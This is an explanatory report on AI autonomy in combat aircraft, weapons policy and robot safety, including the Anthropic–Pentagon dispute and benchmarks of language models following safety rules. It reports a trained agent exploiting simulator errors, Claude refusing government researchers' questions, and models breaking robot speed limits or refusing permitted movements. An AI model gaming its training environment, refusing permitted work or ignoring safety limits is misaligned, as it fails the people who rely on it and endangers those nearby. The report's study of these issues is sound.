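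Measuring a CCA's accident rate will take a large fleet. F-16s have had about three serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours over their service life. Showing with 95% confidence that a CCA is no worse would take about 100,000 flight hours without a serious accident, equal to a year's flying for 500 aircraft at 200 hours each. The Air Force may accept more losses, since it calls these aircraft "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk in combat. But a higher loss rate is harder to accept when the aircraft fly close to a crewed fighter or over a town.

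### Other countries' programmes

Turkey and Australia had both fired live missiles from uncrewed jets by the end of 2025. The Turkish maker Baykar says its Kizilelma shot down an aerial target beyond visual range on 28 November. Ten days later Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat, developed in Australia, destroyed a drone with an AIM-120, according to FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight*.

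| Country | Aircraft | Notable public test | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CCA prototypes | Several aircraft in formation, simulated fights, October 2026 | Software maker |
| Turkey | Kizilelma | Live missile hit, November 2025 | Aircraft maker |
| Australia | MQ-28A | Live missile hit, December 2025 | Aircraft maker and air force |
| Sweden and Germany | Gripen E, with a safety pilot | AI-flown tactics against a crewed Gripen D, June 2025 | Aircraft and software makers |
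| China | GJ-11 | Formation with crewed fighters, November 2025 | Air force video |

The table doesn't rank the countries' software. A missile hit tests the whole chain from detecting a target to guiding the weapon, but a target drone on a range may fly predictably and not shoot back. In the Australian test, a crewed fighter supplied targeting data and an airborne command aircraft gave permission to fire. The MQ-28A moved to a better firing position on its own. The test was a strong demonstration of teamwork between aircraft, but much of the sensing and judgment took place outside the MQ-28A.

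Europe's most advanced public test resembles the X-62A's. The Swedish maker Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E against targets beyond visual range and tell the pilot when to fire. Testing on a front-line fighter shortens the time needed to bring the software into service, but the pilot on board was a safeguard that an uncrewed jet lacks. European companies are also beginning to put mission software into uncrewed prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*.

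China's progress is the hardest to judge. *PLA Daily* reported in 2021 that an AI opponent had shot down an experienced pilot in a simulator. China displayed several large uncrewed combat aircraft at its military parade in September 2025, and an air force video two months later showed the GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 and a J-16D. The parade shows that the airframes or mock-ups exist and the video shows that the GJ-11 flies, but neither shows whether software or a remote pilot chooses the aircraft's movements.

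### How failure shows

An agent that trains in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated F-16 turns slightly more tightly at low speed than the real one, the agent may, over many fights, build its best tactics on turns that the real aircraft can't make. Engineers can check for this before a flight by changing the simulated aerodynamics by a few per cent. If the agent's win rate collapses, it was probably relying on an error. After a flight, they can replay the recorded commands in the simulator and see where the simulated jet's motion differs from the real one's.

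Unfamiliar opponents cause a different kind of failure. An agent trained against ten rival programs may learn their habits, and a thousand wins over them are evidence only about those ten. A better test uses pilots and programs that the developers have never seen and aren't allowed to train against. The September 2023 flights were valuable partly because a human opponent could do something new, although safety rules restricted both sides.

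Real sensors also give false information. *Search* lists radar warnings of threats that aren't there, infrared cameras that lose a target against the sky and radars that give ambiguous ranges. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the aircraft has to estimate its position from its own movements, with an error that can grow by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At 0.8, the error reaches about 6 kilometres after four hours. The boundary software described above would then enforce the boundary in the wrong place, even if the software worked perfectly.

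If jamming cuts the link to the commander, the aircraft can continue only on its old orders. Testers should cut the link both during a quiet patrol and in the middle of a simulated fight, after the situation has changed. L3Harris (2026) announced in July that uncrewed aircraft running its electronic-warfare software and Shield AI's Hivemind had detected and responded to electromagnetic threats on a live test range without human intervention. Both companies sell this software, and a test range contains only the threats testers put there.

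### How many aircraft can one pilot direct?

A fighter pilot already has to fly, watch for threats and manage weapons. A General Atomics vice-president has admitted that handling a tablet on top of this is really hard. The broad instructions in the October F-22 test are meant to reduce this work by letting one order replace many small corrections.

If each uncrewed aircraft needs a decision from the pilot every two minutes and each decision takes ten seconds, one aircraft takes up 8% of the pilot's time and four take up 33%. If a fight starts and each aircraft needs a decision every 30 seconds, four would need 133% of the pilot's time. Two would need 67%, but their requests might arrive together, as the requests from Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

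A pilot supervising too many drones may first make mistakes in their own work, such as late radio calls or missed threats, while the drones seem to perform well. A fair trial would therefore have pilots fly the same simulated missions with no drones, then with one, two and four, and record mistakes by both the pilots and the drones. DARPA has fitted L-29 training jets with sensors that measure pilots' physical responses, to find out whether they trust an AI enough to leave the dogfighting to it and concentrate on the wider battle. Too much trust is also dangerous, because a pilot who is short of time may approve whatever the software suggests.

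One remedy is to have a second crew member control the CCAs while the pilot flies, which Boeing has discussed doing from the back seat of the F-15EX. But the F-22, which is due to work with CCAs first, has only one seat. Another remedy is to let the software make more decisions without human approval. This frees the most time when the fight is moving fastest, which is also when a weapon is most likely to be involved.

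## Deciding who authorises the use of force

Before software may use a weapon with less human approval, somebody has to decide which steps of the attack it will take over. An attack has six steps. If a drone's camera picks up a warm object beside a road, finding is noticing the object, identifying is working out that it is an army truck and not a farmer's, and selecting is choosing it as a target. Approving is deciding that the attack may go ahead, given the law, the orders and the people nearby. The last two steps are firing the weapon and assessing what it hit.

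The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once a person has activated it. Such a weapon is operator-supervised if a person can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three categories to the common phrases "human in the loop", "human out of the loop" and "human on the loop" respectively.

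| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Person or software | Software | Software |
| Identifying | Software may suggest | Software | Software |
| Selecting | Person decides | Person may veto | Person absent |
| Approving | Person decides | Person may veto | Person absent after activation |
| Firing | Software may time the shot | Person may veto | Person absent |
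| Assessing | Person or software | Person or software | Person or software |

A sophisticated missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous, while a crude one that attacks any radar it detects is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the two categories. Classifying one weapon at a time can also mislead. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. If one program finds objects, a second ranks them and a third steers the drone, each may look like an aid to a person even though nobody makes a considered choice at any point.

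### When a person's approval counts

Human authorisation is a person's decision, made with adequate information and time, to allow a particular use of force. Clicking to approve a recommendation that nobody has time to check does not count as authorisation.

In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked the time and training to use it well. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have corrected itself if this crew had waited.

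Even when people have more time, they may not use it to check. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer system had marked for attack in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officer's account is right, his approval added very little, because he checked almost nothing that could have revealed an error by the system.

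An armed force can test its review procedure by planting known mistakes among the recommendations during exercises. If reviewers approve nearly all of these mistakes, the check exists in name only. Reviewers also need evidence other than the software's label, such as the original image, and must be free to refuse. The default matters too, because if reviewers do nothing, the weapon holds fire under a rule that requires their approval but attacks under one that only lets them veto.

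### A worked example: 59 flags

In this hypothetical example, a drone searches an area containing 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile. Its classifier, the software that sorts objects into hostile and other, is right 95% of the time on both kinds.

hostile objects flagged = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

other objects flagged = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

share of flags that are hostile = 9.5 ÷ 59 = 16%

Five flags in six are wrong because harmless objects are so much more common than hostile ones. If half the objects had been hostile, 95% of the same classifier's flags would have been correct. A maker that tests on equal numbers of tanks and tractors can therefore truthfully report a figure of 95%, but that figure is almost useless to a commander facing a valley full of tractors.

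Suppose a person then reviews each of the classifier's flags. We assume that a reviewer with 30 seconds per flag judges 90% of both true and false flags correctly and makes different mistakes from the classifier, while one with 3 seconds rejects only 10% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones.

| Check | Hostile objects attacked | Other objects attacked | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
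| 3 seconds | 9.0 | 44.6 | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |
| 30 seconds, but half the false flags also fool the person | 8.6 | 24.8 | 26% |

The longer check prevents about 45 wrong attacks for one more hostile object missed, and the 3-second check prevents about five. Even with the longer check, more than a third of the attacks are wrong. It also works far less well if the person looks at the same blurred picture as the software, so a second sensor may help more than extra time.

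One reviewer needs about half an hour to check 59 flags at 30 seconds each. If the flags arrive within three minutes, the unit needs ten reviewers or has to let most targets go. For 90% of its flags to be correct without human checks, the classifier could mistake only about one in 940 harmless objects for a hostile one, instead of one in 20.

A commander can also authorise force in advance, for instance by allowing a weapon to attack radars in a stretch of sea for the next 20 minutes. The commander can make a well-informed decision if they know what else is in the area, but the software still picks the individual targets. Under the directive, an operator who specifies only a type of tank or aircraft has not selected a target, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon.

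### The last seconds of flight in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best-documented case of autonomy in the last part of an attack. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that figure includes the many drones that a pilot steers by video until impact. Jamming often breaks the video link just before the drone reaches its target, when it flies low and close to enemy transmitters.

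Terminal guidance deals with this problem. The pilot finds a vehicle, identifies it and marks it on the screen, often from several hundred metres away. Software then tracks the marked patch of the image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. A person has taken the first four steps, and the directive explicitly classes homing on a selected target as semi-autonomous.

Max Makarchuk of Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology agency, told Reuters in October 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that AI guidance would raise the rate to about 80%. Bondar (2025), a CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare, reported a similar rise, from 10–20% to 70–80%. Both sets of figures come largely from people who build or use the drones. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed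 per hit from nearly seven to fewer than two, so even a much smaller gain would justify a cheap guidance module.

The pilot gives up the chance to change the decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the link has failed and a civilian walks up to the vehicle, or its crew climb out with their hands raised, nobody can call the drone off. The tracker may also switch to another object if smoke hides the target.

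Some sources claim fuller autonomy. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself. Neither source is independent, since Saker sells the drones it described and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Bondar found that AI was still assisting Ukrainian soldiers and had not replaced them, but her study is more than a year old, and both sides change their drones within months.

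### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that applies to every weapon or setting. Human judgment here can mean deciding how, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each shot. Operators must have training, clear information about the system's status and a clear way to switch functions on and off. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, so the 3-second check above would not automatically violate it.

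Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the area and time its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or request further input. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. This matters for learned software because its developers may retrain it every few weeks.

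Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which would include an uncrewed jet that fires only at targets a pilot has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases by attacking objects such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

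The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and a law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress when that happens.

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and kills people without supervision can still enter service if the reviewers approve it. The directive's definition of failure specifies that minimising risk doesn't mean never engaging targets. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are.

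The directive may also change soon. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The order, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

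### The arguments over autonomous weapons

Speed is the best argument for autonomy in defence. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about 30 seconds, and several may arrive at once. A ship's crew that insisted on approving each shot might lose the ship. This justifies software that shoots at missiles in places where little else flies that fast, but not software that selects people on a street as targets, because an attacker there can usually wait for a person's approval.

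Jamming also gives attackers a reason to let weapons strike without human permission, since a weapon can't receive permission once its link fails. A person can choose the target before the link drops, as Ukrainian drone pilots do, but this works only for a target already found, such as a truck in view, and not for a mobile launcher that the weapon still has to find.

Autonomy may also save the lives of a force's own soldiers, though remote control already does much of this. Autonomy adds to it by letting one operator send out many drones. The additional drones save soldiers only if they can do the job, and they shift some of the risk to people near the targets.

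The most contested claim is that software could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin (2010), a roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot doesn't panic or take revenge, and can hold fire when in doubt because it need not protect itself. The US government has also argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian harm. But precision helps only if the target is correctly identified, and the worked example shows how quickly errors accumulate when hostile objects are rare. Recognising surrender, or telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, depends on context that a camera may not capture. Settling the dispute would take field trials comparing soldiers and software on the same scenes, and no armed force has published any on a useful scale.

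Critics often start with responsibility. The philosopher Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for choices a machine makes itself, and pointless to blame the machine. The usual answer is that the commander who launches a weapon is responsible for where and when it operates. This works well for foreseeable mistakes, but the commander may not be criminally liable for unforeseeable ones, because criminal law generally requires intent or recklessness. The state can still owe compensation in those cases.

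The objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity would apply even if the software never made a mistake. A machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so critics hold that letting it choose whom to kill treats a person as a mere object. An artillery shell doesn't understand this either, and the gunner often doesn't know the people it kills, but the gunner could have decided against that attack. People who find this difference decisive will want to ban weapons that target people but accept ones that target missiles.

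The same error can also repeat across a whole force, as it did across Waymo's fleet when its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The directive requires software that engineers can reprogram quickly, but they first have to learn of the fault. After a strike behind enemy lines, there may be nobody to report that the weapon mistook a water tanker for a launcher.

Fast machines might also start or widen a war that nobody wanted. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND Corporation war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game with invented forces is weak evidence at best, and uncrewed machines can also calm a crisis. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

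The same example worries people who think that autonomy will make war easier to start. Leaders who don't much mind losing machines may send them where they would not send soldiers. People in an invaded country would reply that cheap machines also make aggression more expensive. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on who has more machines.

### Geneva, November 2026

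States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They still disagree about what to forbid.

| Party | Position | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| China | Forbid weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations | Hardly any weapon meets all five conditions |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | No new limits |
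| United States | No ban; rely on existing law and national policy | Directive 3000.09 stays the main control |
| About 100 states | Binding rules soon | A treaty, with its scope still to be negotiated |
| Red Cross | Forbid unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest | Missile defences could remain, but not drones that select soldiers |

China set out its five conditions in 2018 and kept them in a 2022 paper that separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. A weapon must meet all five to be banned, so an armed force could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch. The Red Cross bases its limit on whether the weapon targets people or objects. Inspectors could apply that more easily than a test of how autonomous the software is, but a drone that attacks trucks will still kill drivers.

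The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports.

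The conference gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The General Assembly votes by majority, so that level of support could be enough there but not in Geneva.

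Some observers and former officers want states to prepare a separate process outside the convention. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and put pressure on other states, while leaving out the largest military powers. For at least two years, the only limits in practice will be the existing law of war and the rules each country sets for itself.

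### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can impose limits too. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified American systems when Hegseth asked the company in February 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence contracts.

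Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like Ukraine's and said fully autonomous ones might later be important for defence. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about whether a supplier should be able to restrict the armed forces by contract.

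Each side has evidence for its case. Trump's order to revise the directive, three months after the designation, shows how easily a government can change a limit that exists only in its own policy. The department told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and cited Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would break Claude's terms of use. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

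The courts have split because the department used two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

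Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

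Even if Anthropic wins, a restriction on fully autonomous weapons would cover only part of the problem. A language model is more likely to be used to sort intelligence and recommend targets than to steer a drone just before it strikes. If an officer had three minutes to approve 59 of the model's recommendations, the resulting attacks would still have a human in the loop, so the restriction would not cover them.

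## Stopping a machine and keeping it secure

An officer who withdraws approval for an attack cannot stop a drone that is already out of radio contact. Every machine that moves needs a safe state (the condition it must reach when something fails) and a way to get there without outside help.

### Four bodies, four ways to stop

A fixed robot arm is the simplest machine to stop. Pressing the emergency stop opens switches called contactors, which cut power to the motors, and brakes in the joints hold the arm still. Engineers usually wire the stop circuit so that the arm runs only while current flows through the circuit, so a cut cable also stops the arm. But a gripper may drop its load when it loses power, and an arm that has pinned someone against a bench stays there until somebody releases the brakes.

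A balancing humanoid falls over when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software.

Four Siemens engineers built a test cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guarded the open side. If somebody broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command by radio. The G1 then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced standstill. Stopping takes longer in mid-step because the robot must first put its raised foot down, and braking too hard can make it fall.

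The G1 also stops if it receives no valid radio message within a set time, at most 192 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues cut the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. With only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

A truck has to leave the traffic lanes before it stops, and its own fault monitoring normally starts that manoeuvre. Losing the radio link to the control centre is less urgent for a truck than for the G1, because the driving software runs on the truck. But without the link, the control centre can't advise the truck or call it back. German law requires a driverless vehicle to bring itself to a safe state if its radio link breaks or an intruder gets into it.

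When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link to its operators, it follows instructions they loaded before take-off, such as circling at a set point until contact returns, flying home, or coming down in an empty area. A software fault can stop the aircraft from following those instructions, as happened to a US Navy helicopter drone, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, in August 2010. It strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

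| Machine | Safe state | What triggers the stop | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Power off, brakes on | Button, light curtain or fault monitor | Stops, if the link carries safety signals |
| Balancing humanoid | Standing still under power | The same devices | Stops and keeps balancing |
| Driverless truck | Parked off the road | Fault monitor on the truck | Drives on or pulls over, depending on law and company rules |
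| Uncrewed aircraft | On the ground, somewhere harmless | Operator or onboard software | Circles, returns or lands as instructed before take-off |

If combat aircraft always turned for home when they lost contact, an enemy could end an attack by jamming their links. But commanders could not recall aircraft that carried on without a link. One compromise is to let an aircraft continue reconnaissance after losing its link but forbid it to fire.

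### Six layers of protection

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. For a robot near people, the measures can be ordered, starting with those that depend least on software and communications.

1. Mechanical limits, such as weak motors, soft covers and end stops in the joints, reduce the harm a machine can do whatever the AI commands.
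2. A safety-rated controller, separate from the AI, checks speed and position and can overrule the AI's commands. Its software is simple, and engineers can estimate how often its hardware fails.
3. Human detection slows or stops the machine when somebody comes close.
4. Model-level refusal means that the AI itself declines an unsafe instruction or breaks off a task.
5. A remote stop lets a person somewhere else halt the machine, provided the link works.
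6. Fleet-wide suspension takes every machine with the same fault out of service, which protects people who have not yet met the fault.

Like a truck's backup brakes, these layers add protection only if they fail for different reasons. If one AI model both detects people and decides whether to refuse a task, a single misread image can cause the third and fourth layers to fail together.

Independence is hardest to achieve when stopping the machine depends on its own balance software, as it does in the humanoid cell. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens calculation of one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours for an ordinary machine's emergency stop, from the button to the contactors. They could use the same methods for their light curtain and controller, but not for the last part of the chain, because the G1's balance software runs on an ordinary computer and has no established failure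 rate. They therefore don't claim that the humanoid's stop is certified.

The last two layers have to leave each machine in its safe state. An order that stopped a whole fleet of trucks at once would leave them standing in traffic. A suspended machine should normally finish its current movement or trip safely and not start another.

### How much room a stop needs

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. Where there is no fence, a company can protect people by keeping the robot far enough away or by limiting how hard it can hit them.

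There is no single safe distance. A simplified version of the calculation is:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + margin

The reaction time runs from the moment a person comes into range until the robot starts to brake. Safety engineers assume the person keeps walking throughout at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and needs a margin of 0.4 metres to cover its braking distance and sensor errors.

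| Reaction time | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Margin | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.12 m | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 1.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.24 m | 1.00 m | 0.40 m | 3.6 m |

The robot needs about 5 square metres of clear floor around it if its reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and about 42 if it is one second, which is more than most living rooms have. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second would still leave it needing 2.9 metres of clearance, because the person's walking accounts for most of that distance.

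A large general model can easily take a second to respond. Developers can stream video to Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 at no more than one frame per second, according to the software company eesel, which reviewed the model's launch documents. A person can walk 1.6 metres between two frames, before the model starts processing the second.

Faster models would shorten the distance, but a safety engineer also needs to know the longest possible reaction time, and a general model's developers usually publish averages. The engineer also needs a very low rate of missed detections. In eesel's copy of Google DeepMind's chart, ER 2 scored 93.0% on a test of whether a person was within a metre. If people came that close 50 times in an eight-hour shift and the model missed 7% of those approaches, it would miss three or four per shift. Some of the errors in the test may have been false alarms,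 so the true number could be lower. But performance level d, a common grade for robot safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Google reports that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. This is useful as an extra layer of protection. In the Siemens cell, a person has to confirm that the area is clear before the robot can move again, so one missed detection can't restart it. Google DeepMind describes the human detection in its earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

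A detection system can be certified if its task is narrow enough. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence, had been certified to ISO 10218, with all its safety functions at performance level d. The arm's own distance sensors slow it when anything enters its range. They only have to detect that something is there, while a general model has to recognise a person in a cluttered picture. The source for the certification is a company announcement, though it names the outside certifier.

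A humanoid needs more room than a robot arm because it takes longer to stop. Ding and colleagues estimated their cell's worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.8 metres. The whole workspace measured 3 by 1.5 metres. They had to restrict the robot's route and speed because a walking robot can also approach the light curtain from the inside.

### Force limits and falling robots

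If a robot is allowed to touch people, it has to stay below limits on force and pressure for each part of the body. An earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, set these limits, and the 2025 standard adopts its approach. A robot may squeeze a hand with up to 140 newtons but press on a face with only 65 newtons, about the weight of 6.6 kilograms. The limits for brief impacts are higher for most parts of the body.

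Limiting the force of a humanoid's arms does not reduce the danger of it falling on someone. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight falling 5.6 metres. Testers should therefore keep people out of the area the robot could fall into, as well as out of its reach.

Existing standards leave this danger largely uncovered. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which means that experts are still reviewing the text.

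More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, who runs standards development at the American trade group A3, said the experts had struggled to agree on what a humanoid is and chose to define the machines by whether they can fall over when the power fails. She expects the standard to be published around May 2028. Companies plan to have thousands of humanoids in factories by then. The standard will not cover home robots.

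Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan to write those standards by 2028, including some on safety. The plan also proposes giving every humanoid a unique identifier, which would make it easier to find and suspend all the robots that share a faulty part.

Until a standard exists, a buyer can ask the maker what the longest measured stopping time was, in which phase of the step it occurred, and how many times the robot fell during the tests.

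### What a model understands about danger

Rules about distance can't ensure that a robot hands someone a knife with the handle first. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, argue that the real reason to use a language model for safety is to make judgments like this, and that simple software should enforce any limit that can be expressed as a number. They then tested whether language models could at least follow numerical limits.

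Researchers gave four small models five rules, including to move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was within 1 metre and to stop when a person was within 0.5 metres. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves but based the types of rule on ISO 10218. Each model went through ten sessions of 100 commands, with made-up sensor readings and no physical robot. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session.

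When the researchers shortened the conversation history to save computing, GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, even though the rules stayed in its context. Routine efficiency changes can therefore affect safety. Some models also refused movements that the rules allowed, which is safe but makes a robot less useful. The models tested are old and small, so these counts are weak evidence about the best current ones.

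*LEASH* (2026) tested newer models on a physical robot, which had to move a cleaver around a person's hand in one task and hand someone a small knife in another. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were tested, and none of them completed either task safely. The two OpenAI models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, but models were more cautious around real people. Simulated tests of refusal are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave beside a person, where it may be more or less cautious than the tests suggest. The physical results come from only two tasks, both involving blades.

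Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks cover more situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. In the first, a model reads descriptions of 319 risky scenes, based on American hospital injury reports, and must say what injury is likely and whether a given action would help. In the second, it watches 287 short generated videos and must identify, among other things, the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. In the third, it receives 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and must point to objects that the robot can handle.

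Three leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. But the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%, and GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower in videos than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the last moment for intervening by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 metres. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The smaller, faster models that could run on a robot generally did worse than the large ones.

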